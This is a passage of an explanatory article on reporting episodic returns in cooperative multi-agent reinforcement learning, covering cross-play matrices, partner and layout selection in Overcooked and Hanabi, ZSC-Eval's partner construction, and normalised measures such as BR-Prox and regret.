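# Reporting episodic returns in cooperative AI evaluation: what averages hide and how to report it

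## What an average episodic return measures

In cooperative reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to do a task together for a shared reward. The agents might be robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse, players of a card game or cooks in a simulated kitchen. Researchers mostly judge such a team by its episodic return, the total reward it earns in one episode, or complete play of the task. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey of 75 papers, *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, that there is only one return to track because every agent on the team receives the same reward.

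The figure reported in a paper is an average of many episodic returns. The tested agent plays with several partners in several versions of the task, and researchers often train it several times from different random starting points.

### The formal setting

The usual model of the task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step the environment is in some state, and each agent gets an observation that may show only part of it. For example, a cook may see only the nearby squares, and a card player may see every hand except her own. Each agent then picks an action using its policy, a rule that turns everything it has observed and done so far into a probability for each possible action. The environment moves to a new state, which depends on all the agents' actions, and the team receives one reward.

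A team's policies taken together form a joint policy, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Its expected return, which Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, define in the standard way, is

$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, $r_t$ is the reward that the team receives at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything random, such as the shuffle of a deck or the agents' own chance choices.

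An episodic return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards in an episode ($\gamma = 1$), so a reward counts the same whenever it comes. The discount factor matters more in training than in reporting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 20 counts for about 12 if it comes at step 50 and less than 0.5 at step 400.

$J$ is a property of the whole team, so replacing one partner can change it even if the tested agent's policy stays the same. A report that an agent scores 150 is incomplete unless it identifies the agent's partners and the version of the task.

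### Overcooked and Hanabi

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks move about a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. Episodes in the paper's experiments last 400 steps, so a return of 200 means the team served ten soups in that time.

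The game has several fixed kitchen layouts. In Cramped Room, both cooks can do every step, and the main difficulty is keeping out of each other's way. In Counter Circuit, a cook can carry onions around to the pot or, less obviously, the two can pass them over a counter. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) say that a problem has required cooperation if the team can solve it but no single agent can. They prove that checking for this property is intractable in general (PSPACE-complete), but in a small kitchen an evaluator can look at which stations each cook can reach. Forced Coordination has the property, while Cramped Room and Counter Circuit do not. The definition covers only whether one agent could finish the task, so two cooks may still be faster together in a kitchen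 where either could manage alone.

In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor with restricted views and hidden information, so a cook sometimes has to work out the recipe from the other's actions. Returns in this version can fall below zero.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed it as a test for AI because each player sees everyone's cards except her own. The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. On her turn a player gives a hint about another player's cards, discards a card or plays one. Each hint uses a token and the team starts with only eight, so good players also infer meaning from a teammate's choice of hint. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks,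 up to 25, but a third failed play ends the game with a score of 0.

Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research on Hanabi ignored the rule that a third mistake reduces the score to zero, and instead counted the cards played before that mistake. Anyone comparing two mean Hanabi scores should check which rule was used for each, since a team that takes risks can score far higher under the lenient one.

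### Familiar partners and strangers

Researchers often train cooperative agents through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with the teammates it trains alongside. Agents tested with these same partners often score very well, but their scores can be a very poor predictor of how they will do with other partners.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show why agents can score well with their training partners but poorly with new ones. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score its value; otherwise they score nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and scores the maximum of 1.0, but which lever it settles on is an accident of training. Agents from separate training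 runs therefore match only about one time in nine, for an expected return of 0.11. Agents that haven't trained together do best with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out without having met. Self-play steers them away from it because it is worth less.

Cross-play means testing separately trained agents together. Zero-shot coordination is the wider aim of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without training with it first. Hu and colleagues meant the term narrowly, for the case where independent designers agree only on a training method and their agents then have to work together. Later papers often apply it to any unfamiliar partner, including humans. Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader research problem, in which teammates may also have goals of their own. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination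 as the special case where everyone's reward is identical.

Evaluators usually lay cross-play results out in a matrix, with one agent per row, one partner per column and a mean return in each cell. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), for instance, has a 20-by-20 matrix for Hanabi, with ten agents from each of two training methods and 50 runs behind every cell. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the arithmetic for two-player games. If $\pi_i^1$ is agent $i$'s policy for the first seat and $\pi_j^2$ is agent $j$'s policy for the second, the cross-play score of the two is

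$$\mathrm{XP}(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2) + J(\pi_j^1, \pi_i^2)\right]$$

which is the mean over both ways of seating them. The average of the diagonal cells is then the self-play score of the training method, and the average of all the other cells is its cross-play score. A large gap between them means that the agents depend on habits they formed with their training partners.

Average returns can differ greatly between self-play and cross-play. On one OvercookedV2 layout where partners must agree on a convention during play, agents from ordinary self-play training averaged 194 with their own partners and −30 with agents from other runs of the same training. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) compares these results with a newer approach, in which a language model writes the policy as a program and revises it after trying it out in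 self-play. Policies that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote this way scored 231 in self-play and 218 in cross-play on the same layout. But Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play returns between runs of one method "necessary, but not sufficient" for coordinating with unfamiliar partners in general.

### The reported score as a nested average

A full evaluation adds more layers. Write $G$ for the return of a single episode. With $L$ layouts, $K$ training seeds (a seed is the random starting point of a training run, so each seed yields a separately trained agent), $P$ partners, two seats and $E$ episodes of each combination, the headline score is

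$$\bar{G} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{2} \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} G_{l,k,p,c,e}$$

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses 12 partners, two seats and five episodes for each combination, which makes 120 episodes per evaluation. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), each baseline agent plays with the other five members of a pool of six, in both seats, for five episodes each, which makes 50 episodes. Running the 120-episode scheme on five layouts with five seeds would produce 3,000 returns, which would be averaged into one headline number.

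Some information goes before any averaging starts. Adding up the rewards within an episode discards their timing.

A pairing is one agent with one partner, in given seats on one layout. The mean of a pairing's returns over episodes averages out luck, but it also hides how much the returns vary from episode to episode. For example, a Hanabi team that scores 20 in every game has the same mean as a team that scores 25 in four games out of five and 0 in the fifth, when it loses its last life.

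The average over seats hides whether the agent can do only one of the two jobs. Carroll and colleagues plotted results with the starting positions switched, and the switch mattered most on lopsided kitchens such as Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. For larger teams, *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) averages over all $n$ seats, placing the tested agent in each in turn and filling the rest with unfamiliar teammates.

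Averaging over partners hides which partners the agent can work with. This would matter less if results clustered around their mean, but Wolski and colleagues observe that cross-play scores tend to be multimodal, meaning they cluster around several separate values. The mean can then fall between these clusters, at a value that few pairings score near.

Averaging over seeds changes the subject. Up to that point the score describes one trained agent; afterwards it describes a training method. For comparing methods that is the right thing to do, but a user deploys a particular agent, and it may be a bad one. In one of Wolski and colleagues' setups, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies than the rest. (In cross-play between seeds the partners are themselves other seeds, so these two layers merge into one average over pairs of agents. Ten seeds give 45 pairs.)

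The last step is averaging across layouts, and published results show how this loses information. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play on each of the five original Overcooked layouts. The mean cross-play returns were 257 in Cramped Room, 278 in Asymmetric Advantages, 96 in Coordination Ring, 138 in Forced Coordination and 59 in Counter Circuit. The average of the five is about 166, and no layout came within 25 points of it. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, the agents did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own training partners, while in Counter Circuit their returns fell from 163 with their own partners to 59 with unfamiliar ones.

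If every combination has the same number of episodes, the nested average in the formula equals the simple average of all the returns, and the order of the layers makes no difference. With unequal numbers, the averages can differ and the order can matter. Suppose an agent scores 200 points in each of 30 episodes with one partner and 0 in each of 10 episodes with another. Averaging each partner's returns first and then averaging the two results gives 100, while pooling all 40 episodes gives 150. An evaluator has to decide whether partners or episodes should count equally, and should state which.

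### What the mean is good for

None of this makes the mean a bad statistic. Someone who will run a team many times, and who cares only about total output, wants to know exactly the expected return. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, write the goal of zero-shot coordination in these terms. For a team of two it comes to finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{U}(\Pi_{\text{test}})}\left[J(\pi, p)\right]$$

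where $\Pi_{\text{test}}$ is the set of partners the agent will meet in deployment and $\mathcal{U}$ means that each is equally likely. A mean over test partners estimates this quantity well if the test partners resemble the deployment partners and turn up in the same proportions. The same goes for the layouts, the seats and the length of an episode.

Wang and colleagues think current practice often fails this condition. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) proposed comparing two agents by drawing a task and a competent team, replacing one randomly chosen member with each candidate in turn, and adding up the scores over many rounds. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate, but even in this early procedure, that result holds only for the given range of tasks and pool of teammates.

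If only the proportions of partners are wrong, readers can correct the average by weighting each partner's mean return by how often that partner will occur. To do this, they need the evaluator to have published a mean for each partner, not just the overall score. For example, an agent that averages 200 with one kind of partner and 100 with another has a mean of 150 on an equal mix, but 110 if nine in ten partners are of the second kind.

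### What the mean cannot settle

Even if test conditions match deployment perfectly, an evaluator may want to know how consistently the agent performs across partners. Each person experiences only the agent's performance with her, so a high average doesn't help someone with whom it performs poorly.

An average episodic return doesn't show how quickly an agent adapts. Mirsky and colleagues list adapting to new information during the interaction as a subtask of ad hoc teamwork, separate from modelling teammates and choosing actions. An agent with a fixed way of playing that suits most partners tolerably well may earn the same total over 400 steps as one that starts badly and improves as it watches its partners. Their totals would differ if the real task were much shorter or longer than the test.

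The mean also doesn't show whether the points came from coordination. Carroll and colleagues used the return as a "proxy for coordination ability" because high returns in Overcooked need good coordination. This argument has some merit in Forced Coordination, where any soup served took two cooks, but it is much weaker in kitchens that don't require cooperation. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that one player in such a kitchen can do the whole task while the other stands idle, and the team can earn about as much as a pair who pass onions to each other. A human partner may even compensate for an agent that does not adapt, so the agent gets a good score because of the human's effort. Cardei and colleagues likewise found policies with nearly identical returns but quite different coordination behaviour.

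### Four agents with the same mean

In an invented example, four agents, A to D, play Overcooked in a kitchen that doesn't require cooperation. Episodes last 400 steps, and each agent plays with the same four partners. Every agent has a mean return of 120, or an average of six soups per episode.

| Agent | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | Mean | How the team earns its points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
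| A | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | At a steady rate through the episode |
| B | 240 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 120 | Twelve soups with partners 1 and 2, none with partners 3 and 4 |
| C | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | Nothing in the first 200 steps, all six soups in the last 200 |
| D | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | D does all the work alone and ignores whatever its partner offers |

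## Choosing the partners and layouts to test on

Agent B in the last example averages 120 only because its evaluator picked two partners it works with and two it doesn't. Its mean would be 240 with only partners 1 and 2, and 0 with only partners 3 and 4. Real agents' mean returns change nearly as much with the choice of partners.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi teams by self-play with a standard algorithm, independent PPO, and varied one training setting, the entropy coefficient. This coefficient sets the size of the bonus an agent earns during training for spreading its probability over several actions. After training, each agent takes its most probable action.

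Two-player teams trained with a coefficient of 0.01 scored 24.51 out of 25 in self-play. In cross-play between training runs that differed only in their seed, the average fell to 15.45. Four-player teams whose agents each came from a different run averaged 0.31. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 increased the two-player cross-play score to 24.45, almost the same as self-play.

| Players | Self-play, coefficient 0.01 | Cross-play, coefficient 0.01 | Self-play, coefficient 0.05 | Cross-play, coefficient 0.05 |
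|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 (at 0.08) | 21.27 (at 0.08) |

An evaluator who looked only at self-play would choose the coefficient of 0.01 for every team size. That choice would be badly wrong in every case if the agents had to play with partners they hadn't trained with.

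The agents fail with unfamiliar partners because each training run produces its own conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which a "blue" hint means "play the first card from the left", though nothing in the rules connects blue with that card. Another run might use red for the same message, or blue for a different one, and a partner from that run will then play the wrong card. Three such mistakes end the game with a score of 0.

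Forkel and colleagues use a small game that resembles the ten levers but adds messages. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They earn 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. A pair that trains together learns a code, such as "on" for cat, and earns 10. But "on" for dog works just as well, so about half of all runs will learn the opposite code. Two agents with opposite codes earn −10, and the average over matched and mismatched pairs is 0. Always showing the animal is the safe choice, like the 0.9 lever, and earns 7.

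The entropy bonus discourages such codes because, when two are equally good, an agent gets a larger bonus for committing to neither. Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting, a large enough entropy coefficient leads every training run to the same policy from any starting point. But in Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at coefficients so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

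### Other seeds of the same method

The easiest unfamiliar partners to find are other seeds of the method under test, since a researcher has usually trained several already. Hu and colleagues introduced this test as "a cheap proxy" for a method's potential with human players. It takes fewer resources than human trials, but training the seeds can still be slow. One two-player Hanabi seed took Forkel and colleagues more than 40 hours on a modern graphics processor, and one five-player seed took more than 100.

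Pairing agents from different seeds is a biased test because they all share the same code, network design and training settings. They may coordinate well for reasons that wouldn't apply to an outside partner. A proper test of zero-shot coordination in Hu and colleagues' narrow sense would need several teams to build the same method from scratch, which hardly anyone has the resources to arrange.

In August 2026 Wolski and colleagues tested whether seeds can substitute for independent implementations. Their procedure, cross-implementation cross-play, pairs agents from different versions of one method's code. They built 22 versions by varying details that separate programmers might choose differently, such as the type and depth of the network, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and the discount factor. They trained each version with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies. They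 discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even in self-play, because an incompetent agent's low score is little evidence about conventions.

Agents from the remaining 11 versions averaged 4.89 with other seeds of their own version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. The difference is well within the statistical uncertainty, so testing with other seeds of the same version, which takes less work, gave the same result here as testing across versions.

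The result covers one game (Yokai), one base algorithm (independent PPO) and one coordination method, Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues designed to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices like the blue hint. A single team wrote all 22 versions, so the test couldn't capture differences in how readers understand the same description. The Hanabi experiments are a reason for caution with other methods. Two programmers might set the entropy coefficient differently, and when Forkel and colleagues paired self-play agents trained with different coefficients, the agents were almost perfectly compatible only if both coefficients were high and close together.

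Training details may also explain why cross-play scores vary so much between papers. In Forced Coordination, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents averaged 138 when paired with agents from other seeds. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 10 for self-play agents in the same layout. A new method's cross-play score is therefore best compared with baselines from the same study.

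### Agents from other methods

Agents trained by other methods are less likely to share the tested agent's habits. They take little effort to use if their developers have released them, but otherwise the evaluator has to train them.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) shows both kinds of cross-play in one matrix, with three seeds of each method. The blocks along the diagonal hold results between seeds of the same method, and the other blocks hold results between methods. This layout makes it easy to see whether an agent coordinates only with agents trained by the same method.

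A variant called one-sided cross-play takes all the partners from methods that don't try to prepare agents for strangers. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) adopted it from Lucas and Allen in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*. They tested six training methods on two-player Hanabi, first between seeds of the same method and then with 40 partners from four kinds of self-play training. The ranking of Off-Belief Learning changed sharply between the two tests. In this method, agents interpret a partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed reference policy, which leaves little room for private codes. Its agents had the highest average of the six between seeds, 23.80, and the lowest with the 40 partners, 3.80. Plain self-play agents averaged 3.96 between seeds and 7.68 with the 40 partners.

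Hui and colleagues may be too harsh in concluding that Off-Belief Learning lacks genuine ability to coordinate with strangers. The 40 partners were trained through self-play, so they probably had private codes, and an agent that takes a hint at face value will misread a partner who means something else by it. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the agent will meet such partners in deployment. Forkel and colleagues point out that methods in this family, including Off-Belief Learning, brought large improvements with bots that imitate human players. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that neither test is perfect, and they publish both scores.

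Their results also show that some partners are easier than others. Nearly every agent scored well with the same few of the 40 partners and poorly with another few. An evaluator could therefore raise or lower every mean in the study by changing the mix of partners.

When rival methods serve as each other's partners, an agent may also meet partners it trained with, or even itself. Wang and colleagues note that this inflates its score. Excluding those partners gives each agent a different test. For example, the pool in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* has agents from five training methods and one that imitates humans. Each plays with the other five, so no two face the same set of partners. Testing every agent with a separate set of partners that none of them trained with avoids both problems.

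A large pool can also be less varied than its size suggests. Wang and colleagues found that populations trained by one method with different seeds, training settings and network designs had learned similar behaviour.

### Human proxies and scripted partners

A human proxy is a model trained on recordings of human play. Once people have collected the recordings and trained the proxy, it can play any number of episodes with little extra effort. For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used proxies built from more than 147,000 games between people. The main worry is how well a proxy represents the people it imitates. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual Overcooked proxies neither reproduce human behaviour faithfully nor cover its variety.

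Scripted partners follow rules that a programmer has written. *PopGen* (2026) uses four in Overcooked:

- One only fetches onions and loads the pot.
- One loads the pot and starts it, but never serves.
- One only fetches a dish and delivers soup.
- One waits at the pot until the soup is cooked, then serves it.

With a scripted partner, the evaluator knows exactly what the partner was trying to do. If an agent fails with the partner that never serves, the agent probably didn't notice that serving was its own job. Scripts can also cover a task systematically, as in *ConventionPlay* (2026), where the test partners represent each of a task's known conventions equally. Because these partners don't come from any training population, they may behave in ways that no tested agent has met.

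However, scripts take expert work, and each new game needs new ones. Wang and colleagues rate the effort as high for that reason. Agents that act at random take almost no work to build, but testing with them can't show whether the tested agent works well with a competent partner.

A scripted partner may also represent how people play. Many Hanabi players use the H-group conventions, a published set of meanings for hints, and members of the community wrote a bot that follows them. Chirra and colleagues gave these conventions in plain English to language models that write policies as programs. The resulting programs did better with the bot than earlier methods, even though they scored below the strongest of those methods in self-play and between seeds. The bot is a good test partner for an agent that will play with people who use these conventions, but it is less informative about how the agent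 will do with partners who have not agreed on any.

### People

People are the most relevant test partners for an agent that will work with people, but they are also the slowest and most expensive. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), each participant spent about 30 minutes on a session that included three four-minute rounds, one with each of three agents, and earned $7 plus a bonus of up to $3. At that rate, 120 episodes with each agent would require 120 participants and cost $840 to $1,200, before any platform fees. With artificial partners, a researcher can run 120 episodes in a simulator as often as they like.

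Human results also depend on who takes part. Wang and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 35 through a university platform, and of the 145 with usable data, 70 had played the commercial Overcooked game. Kang and colleagues attribute their lower scores with humans to differences in the players' experience. People also improve as they play, which gives an unfair advantage to an agent that always comes last, so Wang and colleagues randomised the order of agents and layouts. Human partners can also rate an agent, which provides evidence separate from the scores.

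The choice of partner doesn't always change which method wins. Kang and colleagues tested their agents with other seeds, agents from other methods, human proxies and 40 people, and their own method led in all four comparisons. Together, these results are stronger evidence than any one of them alone, because each type of partner has a different bias.

### How ZSC-Eval builds a set of partners

ZSC-Eval, a toolkit by Wang and colleagues, is meant to provide partners as varied as scripted ones without the work of scripting them. The evaluator specifies what a partner is rewarded and penalised for, and reinforcement learning trains the partner to play accordingly. In Overcooked, the procedure has five steps.

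1. **Draw a preference.** The evaluator lists events in the game, such as taking an onion or delivering a soup, and draws a weight for each. Taking an onion from the dispenser, for instance, can be worth −20, 0 or 10. At most three preferences can be active at once, which rules out very strange characters. The partner's reward at each step is then

$$r_{\mathbf{w}} = r + \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}$$

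   where $r$ is the game's own reward, $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ records which events have just happened and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights. Keeping $r$ in the sum discourages the partner from sabotaging the team.

2. **Train the partner and its best response together.** The partner learns from $r_{\mathbf{w}}$ while a second agent learns from the ordinary reward $r$. The second agent adapts to the partner's habits and so becomes an approximate best response, meaning a policy that earns about as much as anyone could with that partner. Wang and colleagues repeated this to get up to 194 candidates, and dropped any that couldn't deliver a single soup with their best response.

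3. **Describe each best response.** For candidate $i$, the evaluator counts how often each event occurs in the best response's play. The average counts form a vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$.

4. **Choose the set whose best responses differ most.** The similarity of two best responses is $K_{ij} = \boldsymbol{\theta}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\theta}_j$. For any subset $S$ of the candidates, these numbers form a matrix $K_S$, and the toolkit looks for the subset with the largest determinant, $\det K_S$. There are far too many subsets to check, so it samples them at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best.

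5. **Add weaker versions.** The toolkit also includes earlier snapshots of the chosen partners, from the point in training when they earned about half as much with their best response. This gives the test a range of skill as well as of style.

The determinant measures how far a set of vectors spreads out in different directions. Suppose the evaluator counts only two events, loading the pot and serving. If one best response is $(1, 0)$, all loading, and another is $(0, 1)$, all serving, the determinant is 1. If the second is $(0.9, 0.1)$ instead, the determinant falls to 0.01, and if the two are identical it is 0. A set with more partners than counted events always has a determinant of 0, so the measure can't rank sets that large. With raw counts, frequent events also have more influence on the determinant. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* applies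 the same selection rule but first divides each count by the highest value among the candidates.

Comparing best responses helps when choosing partners because partners can look very different and still need the same thing from a teammate. One cook might fetch onions clockwise around the kitchen and another anticlockwise, but if neither ever serves, the best response to both is to serve. A test with twenty such cooks would give a high mean to an agent that can only serve. The four scripts in *PopGen* have a mild form of this problem. Two load the pot and leave the serving to someone else, and the other two serve and leave the loading, so together they call for only about two ways of playing.

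Wang and colleagues tested this with 176 candidate partners in Coordination Ring. When they selected partners for how much the partners differed from each other, the best responses to those partners varied less than when they selected the same number of partners using the best responses directly.

They also compared the toolkit's results with human results. The table shows how five training methods ranked in Counter Circuit with each type of partner. HSP, MEP, FCP and COLE all train an agent with a varied population of practice partners. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation with the human results, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

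| Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

COLE ranked first and HSP fourth with self-play partners, the reverse of their places with people. This is good evidence against relying on self-play partners alone. The evidence for choosing ZSC-Eval over human proxies is weaker. The two tied with a correlation of 0.90 in Coordination Ring, the only other kitchen in the comparison, so ZSC-Eval's advantage comes from five methods in one kitchen. With only five methods, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90.

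HSP trains its agents with partners that have preferences over events, and ZSC-Eval tests agents with similar partners, so HSP may have an advantage in that test. But HSP also came first with people in Counter Circuit, which suggests the advantage doesn't fully explain its results.

Chirra and colleagues raise a more basic objection: partners can be varied and unfamiliar without resembling anyone the agent will meet. Wang and colleagues accept part of this, saying that someone who knows the task must choose the events carefully and that event-based rewards may not fully represent real partners. The determinant spreads the test only over the behaviours that the designer thought to include.

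### Choosing layouts

The evaluator should test the agent in both seats of each layout. Some layouts are asymmetric, and the seats can differ even in a symmetric one. In the experiments of *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, each agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and some of the training rewards go to one agent alone, so an agent may have learned one role better than the other.

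A layout is of little use for comparing agents if they all do equally well on it. Wang and colleagues found that Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages barely separated the methods they tested, and that even plain self-play did well in both. For a similar reason, Kang and colleagues reported their Asymmetric Advantages results in an appendix instead of the main table. Leaving out easy layouts makes the differences between methods easier to see, but the average then covers only the harder layouts. An estimate of how an agent will do in general needs to include the easy ones too.

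Whether a layout separates methods also depends on the partners. In Kang and colleagues' tests with other seeds, Forced Coordination separated the methods well, with average returns ranging from 10 to 160.

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to make a layout more demanding. One is to make the cooks interact more often. In their Blocked Corridor, a passage wide enough for one person is the only link between two halves of the kitchen, so the cooks have to take turns or pass things over the counters. The other is to add recipes, which gives the team more to agree on. Both changes widened the differences between methods.

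The two cooks also need to be able to take account of each other, and agents that see only a very small window can end up working alone on a joint task. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* measured how often partners saw each other in a cooking game called Burrito. With a window of three by three squares, partners in the forced-coordination layout never saw each other. With a nine-by-nine window, partners saw each other most of the time in every layout, and the restriction hardly mattered. The experiments used a seven-by-seven window.

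A good test set includes some layouts that require cooperation, so that any score reflects both agents' work, and some that don't. Layouts that require cooperation may allow only a few ways of working together, and Wang and colleagues note that Forced Coordination involves long waits. The other layouts leave more room for choice. In Blocked Corridor, one cook can carry everything while the other stands aside, or they can divide the work by passing things over the counters. An agent that does well only on layouts that don't require cooperation may be working alone. It's best to report the two groups separately, because in a single average, strong solo work can hide a failure to cooperate.

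Layouts, like partners, can be unfamiliar to an agent. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) keeps some partners and layouts out of training and tests the two separately, which helps explain why an agent fails with a new partner. A new partner often leads the agent into situations it never saw in training, such as a pot with two onions in it and a cook blocking the way. The agent may then fail because it doesn't know what to do there, whoever its partner is. If it also fails on a new layout with a familiar partner, unfamiliar situations are at least part of the problem. If it copes with the new layout but fails with new partners, poor coordination is the likelier explanation.

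Many studies can't run this test because they train a new agent for each layout. Their average over layouts shows how well the training method works on different layouts, not whether any one agent can perform well on more than one.

With language models, the standard layouts may also have been in the training data. Chirra and colleagues tried to rule this out for OvercookedV2. They asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six benchmark layouts, and it named none correctly, yet the policies it wrote still beat every earlier method. A model might know a layout without knowing its name, so their tests on newly designed layouts are better evidence. Policies from separate runs remained compatible on the new layouts too.

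### The episodes behind one mean

All these choices affect a single reported number. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* used the ZSC-Eval procedure to build partners for its cooking games. For Burrito, it defined nine preferences in three groups of three. Each preference can be a like or a dislike, which gives eight combinations per group and 24 candidates in all. For Overcooked, it drew 60 candidates. In both games, it then used the determinant rule to select 12 partners for each layout.

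The 120 episodes behind each layout's mean therefore cover only 12 partners, with five episodes in each seat. Running 20 episodes in each seat would bring the total to 480 and give a more precise average for each partner, but it wouldn't test the agent with any new ones. The same paper's experiment in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, shows how misleading the total can be. The agent played 100 episodes with each of three ready-made bots, so the total was 300, two and a half times as many as for each cooking layout, but with only a quarter as many partners.

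## Comparing each score with the best achievable score

A varied set of test partners will include some with whom no agent could score well. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, estimated the highest return that any policy could earn with each of their test partners. In Counter Circuit, these estimates ranged from 90, with a scripted partner that only plates and delivers soup, to 213, with an agent trained by self-play. A return of 90 therefore matches the estimated maximum with the scripted partner but is less than half the maximum with the trained one. *JaxAHT* (2026), which introduced a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, argues against comparing raw returns across partners for this reason, since a low return may be due to either a poor agent or a weak partner.

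Averaging over layouts causes a similar problem, because every team can serve more soup in some kitchens than in others. In *ROTATE*, the training method FCP had a higher mean return than another method, Minimax Return, in four of the five original Overcooked kitchens, although in one the lead was under a point. Minimax Return was ahead only in Asymmetric Advantages, by 259 to 182. But scores are highest in that kitchen, so Minimax Return has a slightly higher average of the five raw means, at 109.1 to 108.8. Minimax Return trains an agent alongside a teammate that tries to keep the team's return low. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything needed to make soup, its agent learned to work alone.

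### Ratios, regret and layout ranges

Best-response proximity, or BR-Prox, is the measure that Wang and colleagues proposed in ZSC-Eval. It divides the tested agent's return with a partner by the return of that partner's best response, and then aggregates these ratios over partners:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi, S) = \underset{q \in \mathcal{P}(S)}{\mathrm{Aggr}} \left( \frac{J(\pi, q)}{J(\widehat{BR}(q),\, q)} \right)$$

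Here $\pi$ is the tested agent's policy, $S$ is the set of test partners, and $\mathcal{P}(S)$ contains every combination of partners that could join the team. In a two-player game, each $q$ is a single partner. In larger teams, copies of the tested agent fill the seats that $q$ leaves empty. The hat on $\widehat{BR}$ marks an approximate best response, usually an agent trained only with $q$.

$\mathrm{Aggr}$ can be any way of summarising the ratios. Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the values, while *ROTATE* uses the ordinary mean. BR-Prox scores from two papers may therefore differ even if the ratios are identical.

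Regret is the difference between the same two returns:

$$R(\pi, p) = J(BR(p), p) - J(\pi, p)$$

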